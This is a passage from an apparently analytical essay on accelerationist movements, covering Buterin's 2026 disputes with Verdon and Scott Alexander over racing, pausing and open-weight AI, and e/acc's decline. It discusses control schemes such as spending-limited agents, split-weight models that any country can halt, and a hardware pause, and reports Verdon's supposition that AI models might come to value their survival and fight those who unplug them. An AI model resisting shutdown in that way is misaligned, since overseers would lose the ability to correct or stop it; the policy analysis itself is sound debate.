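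The two programmes also treat danger differently. D/acc's supporters can use Buterin's test of whether a technology favours attack or defence, whereas BIO's list of rewards includes product sales, trading volume and community size, but not outbreak prevention. People who use the bio/acc tag don't necessarily want unrestricted access to dangerous tools. Most of the projects concern ageing, and a gene therapy that one patient chooses to take cannot spread to other people. But the label provides no test for deciding which tools to avoid.

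Many people want both speed and restrictions, and some of them work on the most powerful tools. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty quotes Amodei's view that biology is probably where scientific progress can most directly improve human life. Amodei imagines AI helping to prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, and his company maintains the biological thresholds described above. One of Hanania's readers still leaned towards acceleration in infectious disease, because fast work on mRNA vaccines had helped against Covid, but called it "less of a slam dunk" than IVF. Another expected the benefits of biotechnology to vastly outweigh the harm, but thought people should not pretend there would be no harm.

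Restricting dangerous tools is also difficult for d/acc, because screening DNA orders works best when a few companies fill nearly all of them, and Buterin usually wants to remove such central checkpoints. His village "bio printer" would let people make vaccines when distant factories fail or refuse to help, but it would also let them avoid the factories' checks. Manufacturers could build screening into the printer, and his proposal to make owners liable when somebody hijacks their equipment would give owners a reason to keep the screening on. Somebody would still have to decide what the printer should be blocked from making and update the list as new threats appear. Villages would then depend on a central body again, unless they could reject its updates, which would leave them with an unrestricted tool.

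## Buterin's 2026 disputes with Guillaume Verdon and Scott Alexander

Buterin's problem with DNA screening, that somebody has to decide which uses of a tool are too dangerous, also came up in two public disputes he had about AI in 2026. In March he debated Verdon, who wants people to develop AI as fast as possible. In November he argued with Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Alexander thinks AI might kill everyone but wants the most careful companies to stay ahead in the race to build it.

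### The debate with Verdon

a16z crypto, the crypto arm of Andreessen's firm, released the debate on 25 March as a podcast episode titled *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. According to the episode notes, d/acc aims to avoid "concentration of power and loss of control". Eddy Lazzarin, the crypto arm's chief technology officer, and Shaw Walters, the founder of Eliza Labs, which makes software for AI agents, also took part. The firm was friendly to Verdon. Andreessen had put him on his list of patron saints, and a16z also lists an episode with Lazzarin called "The Case Against an AI Pause".

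The conversation lasted more than an hour and a half, including about 21 minutes near the start on thermodynamics, entropy and civilisation. The physics is relevant to whether anyone can steer acceleration. If Verdon is right that the universe favours whatever captures and uses more energy, a society that rejects a powerful technology will lose to one that uses it. Buterin accepts part of this, since he has argued that civilisations run by machines would outperform those run by people. But he also credits the recovery of the ozone layer to a treaty, so he thinks people can sometimes agree to give up something useful. The treaty is a modest precedent for AI, because no country expected refrigerants to give it a military advantage.

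Both men had feared concentrated power for years, and their programmes overlap most on that subject. Verdon wanted to prevent it by letting many companies compete, but Buterin thought one might pull so far ahead that competition would end. They spent about 18 minutes discussing open source, open hardware and "local intelligence", meaning AI that runs on machines its users own. An open model is of limited use to people who must rent computers from a large company, because the company can cut them off. Verdon's firm designs AI chips, and Buterin had set aside some of his ether for open hardware that January. Cheaper and more efficient chips would help people run AI at home but also weaken Buterin's soft pause, which exempts consumer hardware.

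Buterin and Verdon spent only about eight minutes on whether to slow AI down. They had agreed on one practical matter that winter, when Buterin rejected Sanders's call for an immediate moratorium on data centres. They differed about emergencies, because Buterin's soft pause requires the sort of international authority that Verdon distrusts.

Discussion of autonomous agents and artificial life took about 18 more minutes. An agent pursues a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. Verdon had long looked forward to intelligence that did not depend on biology, while Buterin had argued in 2023 for tools that keep a person involved throughout. The last topic was crypto as a "trust layer" between humans and AI. An agent can hold cryptocurrency without a bank account, and its owner can have a blockchain program control the money. The program might let the agent spend $50 a day and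 require the owner's signature for anything more. That limits the damage from a careless or hijacked agent if the program has no flaws, but it does not restrain an agent that can get money elsewhere or persuade its owner to sign.

### Stop unilaterally, or stay in the race

By November Buterin was arguing with Scott Alexander, who shared most of his fears. Alexander's essay *Against SURA* criticizes the view that people who believe AI could end the world must stop building it whatever anyone else does. He thinks this view has become a consensus among rationalists and effective altruists. He named it SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", and complained that it includes no plan in case the race continues anyway.

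His definition, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, covers companies, employees and countries that are "alignment-pilled", meaning convinced that aligning AI matters a great deal. Under SURA, such a company must stop even if it expects its rivals to carry on. Such employees should quit, even if they work on alignment and think their company is better than its competitors. Such a country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects China, for example, to keep going.

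Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A. He calls the alternatives, if there isn't one, Plan C. In Buterin's summary of Plan C, the companies that take AI alignment seriously race to get as far ahead of the others as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause, or if only one such company is left, it pauses alone. They then put all their effort into making one AI safe, and release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

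According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks Plan A, a global pause, probably won't happen, so a large share of the futures in which humanity survives depends on Plan C. For a pause, campaigners have to alarm the public, educate politicians and develop ways to verify that everyone has stopped. Plan C needs the leading companies to employ people who care about alignment. If all those people resign and the pause fails, somebody else will build superintelligence with less care. Alexander therefore wants people to support Plan A while preparing for Plan C, and he thinks SURA harms the chances of both.

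Some invented numbers show what this argument depends on. Suppose a global pause has a 10 percent chance of happening, and humanity would survive 90 percent of the time with a pause and 40 percent of the time under Plan C. The total chance of survival is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45.

If mass resignations raised the chance of a pause to 15 percent but cut survival under Plan C to 30 percent by weakening the careful companies, the total chance of survival would fall to 39 percent. But if Plan C offered only a 5 percent chance of survival to begin with, and the resignations cut this to 3 percent, the total would rise from 13.5 to about 16 percent. People who think alignment is nearly hopeless in a race can therefore favour SURA by the same reasoning that leads Alexander to oppose it.

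In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) sided with Alexander. He argues that AI companies can reduce the danger by spending more on monitoring or by delaying when something looks risky, but only if they have some market power and a lead over the trailing companies. If the leaders paused now, he says, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. Mechanize, an AI start-up, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

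Mowshowitz accepts that Plan A is unlikely and considers this Alexander's best point. But he thinks reasonable versions of SURA would probably help even Plan C, and that people who leave a major laboratory while raising the alarm obviously attract attention. He thinks the burden of proof is on the people who stay, and that they need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone.

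Alexander's definition also leaves out a more moderate kind of unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one leading company stop its capability research, invite others to follow, and resume if they don't. During the pause, it would move staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. A company with a six-month lead that paused for two months would still be about four months ahead if nobody followed. The company could also define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating one definition for the whole industry.

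Alexander had thought it simpler to ask companies to promise to stop if others do. Irving replies that such a promise would require a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do. Irving's plan requires the same judgement, but only after a company has stopped, when it decides whether to resume.

### Two versions of the same race

Buterin published *Contra Scott on SURA* on 28 November. He wrote that he had medium confidence in all of it, and that he had counted Alexander among his five greatest heroes since he was a teenager. He began by comparing Plan C with a tweet by Suhail, an American technology entrepreneur, whose attitude he called "openly domineering and jingoistic". He found Alexander's tone wise and careful by comparison, but thought "functionally, the two plans amount to basically the exact same thing". By his account, both rest on the argument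 that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it before the bad guys do.

Earlier in 2026, before this quarrel, Buterin had criticised Anthropic for complaining that open-source competitors lacked safety guardrails, according to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, and asked why Anthropic should decide which guardrails were suitable. He feared that AI safety was becoming hard to distinguish from the attitude that "our company/our country deserves to run the world". With Verdon, Buterin had to argue that AI was dangerous enough to need steering, whereas the supporters of Plan C agreed that it was dangerous and cited the danger as their reason to go faster.

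Buterin based his reply on a distinction Alexander had drawn in *Guided by the Beauty of our Weapons*. Symmetric weapons work equally well for anybody, while asymmetric weapons work better for people who are in the right. Violence is symmetric because a bad man's punch hurts as much as a good man's. Logical debate is asymmetric, at least in good conditions, because the side with the truth can find better evidence. Alexander argued that people who rely on symmetric weapons can win only by coincidence. Buterin classed Plan C as a symmetric weapon, and a technological lead fits that description, since it gives power to whoever holds it.

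Buterin draws on the same writings for a rule much like the Golden Rule, that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He thinks most conflicts are between sides that each have good reason to believe they are right. As an example, he cites a Chinese podcast about the Bitcoin community's war over the size of its blocks, which limits how many transactions the network can handle. The presenter describes the war as a tragedy in which two ideals with loyal believers collided and one had to die. Buterin argues that a person who forces their own idea of justice on others in such a conflict begins to look no different from a selfish one.

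Applying the rule to AI means considering what happens if several laboratories adopt Plan C. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports his view that each might start to treat faster development or weaker safeguards at the others as a threat, even though all of them claimed to be protecting the public. Keeping a lead would reward secrecy and an ever narrower idea of who can be trusted. Yet the pause at the end of Plan C requires these same laboratories to trust one another. If three companies had to stop together, and each independently had an 80 percent chance of doing so, all three would stop only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Years of racing would probably make each one less likely to stop.

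Buterin also doubted some of Plan C's technical premises. The plan works only if people can align a powerful system and separate its capabilities from its safety properties, and if the leader can keep control under the pressure of the race.

The lead also limits how long the final pause can last. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If the same gap held for AI in general, and the makers of the open-weight models did not join the pause, the careful companies would have at most seven months to make a superintelligence safe, whereas Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown.

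Racing harder might lengthen the lead, but it would also bring the dangerous moment closer. Suppose a company doubles its lead from five months to ten and reaches that moment a year sooner as a result. It gains five months of work on the dangerous system but loses twelve months of work beforehand. This is worthwhile only if researchers learn more than 2.4 times as much (12 / 5) in a month with the dangerous system as in a month with weaker ones. That may be true, because some failures might not appear in weaker models, but supporters of Plan C need to argue for it.

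Buterin's larger complaint is that AI intellectuals in the San Francisco Bay Area have gone from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he says technologists used to admire open-source software and internet protocols that anyone could use without permission, but now debate which company, country or elite should control powerful systems. He noted that major AI laboratories' plans for sharing the gains focus on their own countries' citizens. People elsewhere would have no enforceable claim, so a California laboratory's promise of benevolence is worth less to someone in Nairobi or Jakarta.

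### Ukraine and the doomsday device

Alexander answered on Twitter within a few days, and Pace (2026) quotes part of the answer in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Alexander wrote that he too favoured symmetric treatment and bargains in which everyone wins, so his first choice was a mutual pause that included governments, and his second was a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. He accepted Buterin's point that those companies might fail to agree, but said he had never suggested that people who try for such a bargain and fail should press the better side to surrender.

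He offered four comparisons. He dislikes both American parties but supports the Democrats as the lesser evil, and would not ask their candidates to drop out and let the Republicans win. He thinks war is evil but would not ask Ukraine to surrender, or good people to desert its army. He wants nuclear disarmament, but not by one country while its enemies keep their weapons. He hates Twitter but stays on it, because if all the honest people left, bad people would dominate the public square.

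Buterin and Alexander disagree partly because they use SURA to mean different things. Buterin describes it as an individual act, in which someone who believes their frontier company is recklessly building a world-ending technology leaves at once, then explains their concerns to the media and governments. Alexander includes companies and whole countries, and his comparisons mostly concern surrender by an entire side. One engineer's resignation hardly changes a company's lead, whereas a national ban might give the lead away, so a person could agree with Buterin about resignations and with Alexander about national bans.

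Pace thought Alexander's comparisons made the safer side look too safe, and he offered three of his own. In the first, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. He asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In the second, firing more than a hundred nuclear weapons would cause human extinction. One country is secretly racing to build enough weapons to threaten extinction and take power, and another races to do the same first. In the third, which is almost literal, a company working on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety than its competitor's, and an employee has to decide whether to stay.

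A Ukrainian victory would not endanger humanity, whereas the winner of a race to superintelligence might kill everyone by mistake, even with good intentions. Alexander's comparison to nuclear weapons is closer, since they could also kill people on every side. But a country can keep nuclear weapons for decades as a deterrent without using them, while Plan C ends with releasing the AI.

Pace's comparisons also have a weakness, because the Mexican government in his story can arrest both groups, while no existing authority can do the same to the world's AI companies. Alexander already prefers that both sides stop. He is asking what the less reckless side should do when nobody will stop the other one, and only Pace's questions about individuals address that. The answer depends mostly on how likely a careful company is to build a safe superintelligence. An employee's work there resembles supplying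 Ukraine if the superintelligence would probably be safe, but resembles working on the doomsday device if it would probably kill everyone.

### Open weights and split models

EconoTimes reports that Buterin suggested milder options for people who think their work at an AI company is too dangerous. They could resign and publicly explain why, leave the field with dignity, or move to work devoted entirely to social benefit. For society as a whole, he still proposed d/acc, which would spread defensive AI tools widely enough that no organisation has a decisive advantage. He also wanted cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight.

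His position on open-weight models had become more openly political. In the November essay he expressed sympathy for the laboratories that publish them, in China and elsewhere. By September, Hedlin writes, most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, including Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3. Buterin argued that such models help people defend themselves and keep countries from depending on a few firms. He also said outsiders should not lump all these laboratories together, and he found it hard to take seriously the accusation that they are "distillation attackers". Distillation means training one model on another's output, which lets developers copy some of its abilities without paying for all the original research.

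The programmer Simon Willison describes an open letter that took a similar position, defending open weights and, to his surprise, distillation. The letter argues that relying on closed models is not inherently safe, because intruders can breach them and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. If a few providers control the most advanced AI, each becomes a single point of failure. With open weights, many researchers can look for vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. Willison thinks the letter was meant to head off any US government attempt to restrict open models on safety grounds.

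These are good reasons to fear a monopoly, but they do not remove the danger of publishing. Hedlin points out that users can often easily remove an open model's safeguards, and the criminals behind that autumn's cyberattacks used cheap open models. He wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, since otherwise it will leave the field to China. Such models would reduce dependence on Chinese ones without leaving everyone dependent on closed American ones, though American developers would have to make safeguards that still work after other people modify the models.

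Open weights also work against Plan C. Each month they cut from the careful companies' lead is a month less for those companies' final pause. Alexander's supporters can fairly say that Buterin would leave the companies less time for safety. Buterin can reply that no company should hold such a lead, but this is reassuring only if relying on many people with strong AI to defend themselves is safer than relying on one company to behave well.

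In the last part of his essay, Buterin asked how he would approach safety if he were more convinced that superintelligence was near and more opposed to open weights. EconoTimes reports that one proposal for someone with those views is a "transparent sandbox" that physically splits a model's weights across jurisdictions, so that no organisation can easily control the complete set.

One way to build it would be to split a language model's layers equally among data centres in three countries. The model passes numbers through every layer in turn each time it produces a word or part of a word, so any country could stop it by refusing to pass the numbers on. If a full circuit took a fifth of a second, one conversation would advance by about five words a second. That is bearable for a chat but slow for an agent with a long task, although the system could handle many conversations at once.

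Like the three signatures in Buterin's soft pause, the split would give each participant a veto. Everyone would have to be sure that nobody had kept a complete copy, so the countries would need to divide the training as well or supervise it closely. The split could not protect a model whose weights were already public, because anyone could download all three parts.

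## Did the offshoots draw people away from e/acc or soften it?

By 2026 some people were calling e/acc dead, more than two years after d/acc and other labels began to compete with it. The offshoots could have affected e/acc in several ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

People may have left e/acc for an offshoot. The clearest evidence would be users replacing "e/acc" with "d/acc" in their profiles, ideally with a post explaining why. Newcomers may also have chosen an offshoot when they would otherwise have joined e/acc. This is harder to show, but a survey could ask them which labels they had considered.

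E/acc's leaders may also have changed their claims, in which case their statements from before and after November 2023 should differ. If a leader credited Buterin for the change, that would settle whether he influenced it. Finally, the offshoots may only have given a label to people who had never belonged to e/acc. Those people would have held the same views, or done the same work, before the label existed.

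### Nobody has counted the labels

No one is known to have systematically counted these labels in Twitter profiles or studied how the accounts that use them are connected. Santiago Cortés counted e/acc's forks in December 2023 but not their users. Bashir told her that a few months earlier he had noticed the e/acc tag on more and more profiles. The New Atlantis lists some technologists who endorsed e/acc, including co-founders of the software companies Notion and Intercom, but the list doesn't show who later left.

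A count is feasible, since Jones tracked pronouns in American bios for years. Researchers would have to follow the same accounts over time, because totals can mislead. Suppose 10,000 profiles carried "e/acc" at the end of 2023 and 6,000 did two years later, while "d/acc" rose from none to 2,000. The totals would be the same whether all 2,000 d/acc users were former e/acc supporters, or none were and 4,000 people had dropped "e/acc" without adopting another label.

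A network study of whom d/acc users followed and replied to before Buterin's essay could help distinguish these cases. Users who mostly talked to Verdon and his friends probably came from e/acc, while those who mostly talked to Ethereum developers or AI safety researchers probably didn't. The study would still miss people who use both tags and people who delete a tag but keep the opinions.

### Where the offshoots' supporters came from

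No prominent e/acc supporter is known to have switched to d/acc and explained the decision. Andreessen shared Buterin's essay, but there is no sign that he changed labels.

Grimes is the best-documented example of someone between the camps. In March 2023 she warned e/acc's founders, "You are freaking people out", and said that people at non-profits were panicking and pushing for regulation. Later that year she played a DJ set at "Keep AI Open", a party that DT Next's *The Automation Race* calls "a coming-out bash of sorts" for the movement. She could object to e/acc's ideas and still perform at its party, so she had no need to join a rival group.

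Most of the known participants in d/acc came from outside e/acc. Clifford had worked on AI safety for the British government, the speakers in Bangkok included biologists and Ethereum developers, and AI safety groups recruited participants for the def/acc hackathons. In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin wrote that people who had worked on defensive technologies for years were becoming more aware of each other's work through the d/acc label.

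Some readers also recognised their own opinions in d/acc. *reply to vitalik on d acc* (2025) calls it "impressively similar to my thinking" but also lists Buterin among the influences on that thinking, so he may have helped to form the view before he named it.

The evidence therefore best supports the idea that d/acc gave a name to people who had never belonged to e/acc. But that evidence comes mainly from event programmes and published essays, which record organisers, speakers and writers. An anonymous programmer who replaced "e/acc" with "d/acc" in their bio would not appear in them.

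Such programmers are also the most likely to have chosen d/acc instead of e/acc. A young crypto developer in 2024 might have liked e/acc's optimism and distrust of regulators, then found that Buterin offered both along with some concern about AI. No survey shows how often this happened. People choosing d/acc over e/acc probably doesn't explain attendance at the hackathons, because people who follow AI safety groups would have had little reason to join a movement that began by mocking them.

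Eu/acc may have gained supporters for e/acc's ideas instead of taking them away. It kept the hostility to regulation and had Verdon's approval.

Verdon says that e/acc has won converts from the other side too. In a July 2026 interview on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold, he said he gets messages "all the time" from former doomers who had been depressed about the future. He said some had started companies instead of joining an AI safety laboratory. He gave no figures, and people whom e/acc failed to persuade have little reason to write to him.

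### Verdon on extinction

Verdon's statements are the best record of whether e/acc's leadership softened. In 2023 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI at or near zero. According to a reader's comment on *based beff jezos and the accelerationists*, he also argued that AI would not kill everyone because a world with less consciousness would be less valuable. That is a reason to hope AI will spare people, but not evidence that it will.

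By July 2026 he was relying on "hyperstition", the idea that believing in a future helps bring it about. He told Hsu that people who obsess over AI doom make it more likely, much as researchers who worry about dangerous viruses might study them and cause a laboratory leak. This argument fits poorly with a risk of zero, because nobody can make an impossible event more likely.

He also said that today's AI models have little or no interest in their own survival, but that if this changed, people who wanted to unplug machines and bomb data centres could provoke a war with the models. He accepted that a disaster was possible, but he blamed it on the people who fear it, and his remedy was for them to stop worrying. He did not propose any of the precautions that AI safety researchers want.

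His views on human successors had barely changed. In 2026 he again compared his critics to people who attacked Galileo. He told Hsu that people who stay exactly as they are will slowly die out. He said others might change their genes with AI's help or merge with machines, and some machines would have no connection to humans. He was "at peace with all these paths". He hoped for a symbiosis in which AI lengthens human lives, but this was not much of a change, since he had already told Grimes in 2023 that he wanted AIs that work for humans.

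### Verdon on regulation

The clearest change concerns central control. Verdon told Greer, "I think my views have evolved," and said he used to want pure decentralisation but now thought some balance was important.

In 2022 he had cited the loss of information on its way up to regulators as a reason to leave decisions to the market. In 2026 he argued that only a few bits of control should come down from the top because only a few bits of information reach it. His model was the Federal Reserve, which he described as making one choice and leaving the rest to companies.

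By that standard, Buterin's hardware pause is a fairly modest form of central control, because its only command is a weekly yes or no. Verdon still rejects a pause. He told Greer that America and China would secretly carry on even if they agreed to one, because there is too much to gain. Buterin designed the locks to make such cheating harder, so the two men disagree partly about whether the locks would work.

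Verdon's concession has had no practical effect so far. He said that "maybe we can have some regulation for AI", but that no current proposal had the right scope. He thought it best to have no regulation until people understood how the technology works, but he did not say how anyone would know when they did.

By 2026 Verdon also wanted new constitutional limits on government. He proposed extending the First Amendment, which protects free speech in America, to "synthetic speech", and creating an equivalent of the Second Amendment, the right to bear arms, for AI computing power. The second proposal is much the same idea as a sign at the "Keep AI Open" party in 2023, which showed a diagram of a neural network with the words "Come and Take It", a slogan popular with American gun owners. Turning that idea into a proposed constitutional right is hard to call moderation.

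### Verdon on concentrated power

Verdon sounds most like Buterin when he talks about concentrated power. He told Hsu that the greatest danger is a huge gap in AI capabilities, because a company or country with far better AI could predict what others would do and control them. He wanted to spread AI as widely as possible and called open source a useful but imperfect way to do it. He said that not everybody needs a supercomputer in the basement, but that the gap should be smaller.

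He also said that the answer to harmful AI is better AI that makes computer networks and biological systems more robust. A d/acc supporter could agree, but Verdon expects defences to improve as part of general progress, whereas Buterin wants people to choose them deliberately.

Verdon was worried about centralised power before Buterin wrote his essay. It is a theme of the July 2022 notes. Moment of Zen's March 2023 debate, *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate*, covered e/acc as a "bottoms-up" movement for about 19 minutes. By 2026 he was criticising Anthropic in particular, accusing it of being obsessed with creating a single dominant AI.

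Verdon gave the interview four months after a16z crypto released his debate with Buterin, but he did not mention Buterin or d/acc. He drew instead on Land, the neuroscientist Karl Friston and the physicist Stephen Wolfram. He may have absorbed some of Buterin's arguments without crediting them, but there is no direct evidence that Buterin changed Verdon's mind.

### Beff Jezos as a character

Verdon's tweets are a poor baseline for measuring any change, because he says he wrote them in character as Beff Jezos, whom he described to Greer as an "instrumental character". He thought opinion on any subject would settle at two extremes, because Twitter's algorithm rewarded violent agreement and violent disagreement. In the San Francisco Bay Area, AI safety was already one of those extremes. He said his own opinions might lie somewhere between safety and unfettered acceleration, but he took the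 opposite extreme to balance the debate. He could also post a hundred short tweets in a day, while a long and careful one took a long time to write and got few readers.

If this is true, the tweets exaggerated his beliefs, and he seems more moderate now partly because he stopped exaggerating. But the claim is convenient in hindsight, and nobody can check what he privately believed in 2022.

Some evidence from the time supports Verdon. When Forbes identified him in December 2023, he called himself "just a gentle Canadian" and said that the algorithm amplified the persona's intensity, as Santiago Cortés noted. His willingness to debate his opponents in 2026 was not new either, since the founders had spent about 18 minutes of the Moment of Zen episode on "the case for AI safety".

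Comparing his long interviews with one another is fairer than comparing an interview with his tweets, and it shows much less change between 2023 and 2026. He came to accept a small amount of central control in principle and became more specific about gaps in capability, but he still opposed any immediate regulation.

### How e/acc changed d/acc

Influence also ran the other way, because people could adopt the d/acc label without its caution. In *d/acc: one year later*, besides the self-described d/acc people who pursued offence, Buterin described a more moderate group who were excited about decentralised AI but paid too little attention to defence. He did not estimate the group's size or say whether its members had come from e/acc.

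These people would distort any count of profiles. If 1,000 people changed "e/acc" to "d/acc" but 700 of them kept building the same things, the count would include 1,000 defections, although only 300 people had changed what they did.

Other e/acc supporters could treat d/acc as a branch of their movement. Santiago Cortés described the forks she counted as "within e/acc", and Buterin encouraged this reading by calling d/acc a more selective subspecies of e/acc. This made d/acc easier to accept, but a supporter could accept it and take an interest in vaccines without changing any other e/acc belief.

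Verdon argues for variety, so he has a reason to welcome such offshoots and can see a new one as a sign of health. In 2026 he told people who value the biological substrate to accelerate it, apparently using "bio/acc" as a verb. He had given Grimes much the same advice three years earlier.

E/acc seems to have weakened what some people meant by d/acc, but Buterin's own programme did not move towards e/acc. In 2025 he added liability rules and a hardware pause, both of which go against e/acc's demand for little or no regulation.

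### Other explanations for e/acc's decline

A 2026 essay, *the slow death of the accelerationist*, describes e/acc as mostly dead, with little or no mention of it on Twitter or popular technology podcasts. According to the essay, the movement may have last peaked in the summer of 2024, more than six months after Buterin published *My techno-optimism*. Xenogothic noticed "a flurry of activity amongst the e/acc set" in December 2023, just after Buterin's essay appeared. If d/acc had quickly drawn away many supporters, e/acc should have weakened sooner. This timeline rests on two writers' impressions, but it is the only one available.

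The essay attributes the decline to AI becoming ordinary. Believing in AI had set e/acc supporters apart only until everyone agreed that it mattered. The essay compares them to early computer hackers, whose identity faded as the internet became a commercial tool. AI had also brought worries about jobs and a flood of mediocre apps, which made unlimited optimism harder to sustain.

A reader of the essay offered a political explanation. E/acc had become tied to Donald Trump's movement, and both got what they wanted. E/acc got a technology industry free to build without regulation, and a philosophy may naturally fade once its main demand is met. Neither the essay nor this reader suggests that people left for d/acc.

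E/acc seems to have become more partisan. The New Atlantis reports that e/acc supporters split roughly evenly between left and right in an early Twitter poll, though the poll was too informal to measure how many left-wing supporters later dropped out. Mark Pincus, who founded the games company Zynga, mentioned e/acc in his comments on Trump's 2024 election win. By July 2026 Verdon was calling himself "aligned with the current admin" and praising its AI policy as libertarian and deregulatory.

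He also told Greer that his side had won the fight against over-regulation, "at least for now". A friendly government may explain his more relaxed tone. It explains his new tolerance of central control less well, because in the same interview he said governments were the last ones he wanted in charge of AI.

Verdon's unmasking as Beff Jezos may also have mattered, since a named chief executive has employees and investors to think about. But Verdon already sounded calmer in long conversations than on Twitter. When Greer asked how exposure had changed things, Verdon mostly explained that he had been anonymous because he felt watched at Google and wanted people to judge his ideas without knowing his status. He did not say that losing his anonymity had changed his views.

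AI's progress best explains his emphasis on capability gaps. In 2023 he listed several companies that were catching up with OpenAI. By July 2026 he was complaining that OpenAI and xAI had nothing to match Anthropic's Mythos models. He cited Anthropic's recent trouble with the administration over those models as proof that concentrating AI had backfired on the company. He also thought debate about machine consciousness was becoming serious as AIs began to persist over time. He could have reached all these views by following the news, without reading Buterin.

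E/acc's supporters do not seem to have moved to d/acc in large numbers. D/acc's known events dwindled as e/acc faded, leaving one small salon by 2026. Large e/acc meet-ups in London have reportedly stopped, while smaller ones continue under other names. Many former supporters may simply have stopped using the e/acc tag.

Verdon does not accept that the movement is over. He told Hsu that he was preparing papers with researchers from Friston's circle, and he described Elon Musk's plans for SpaceX as "straight up e/acc gospel".
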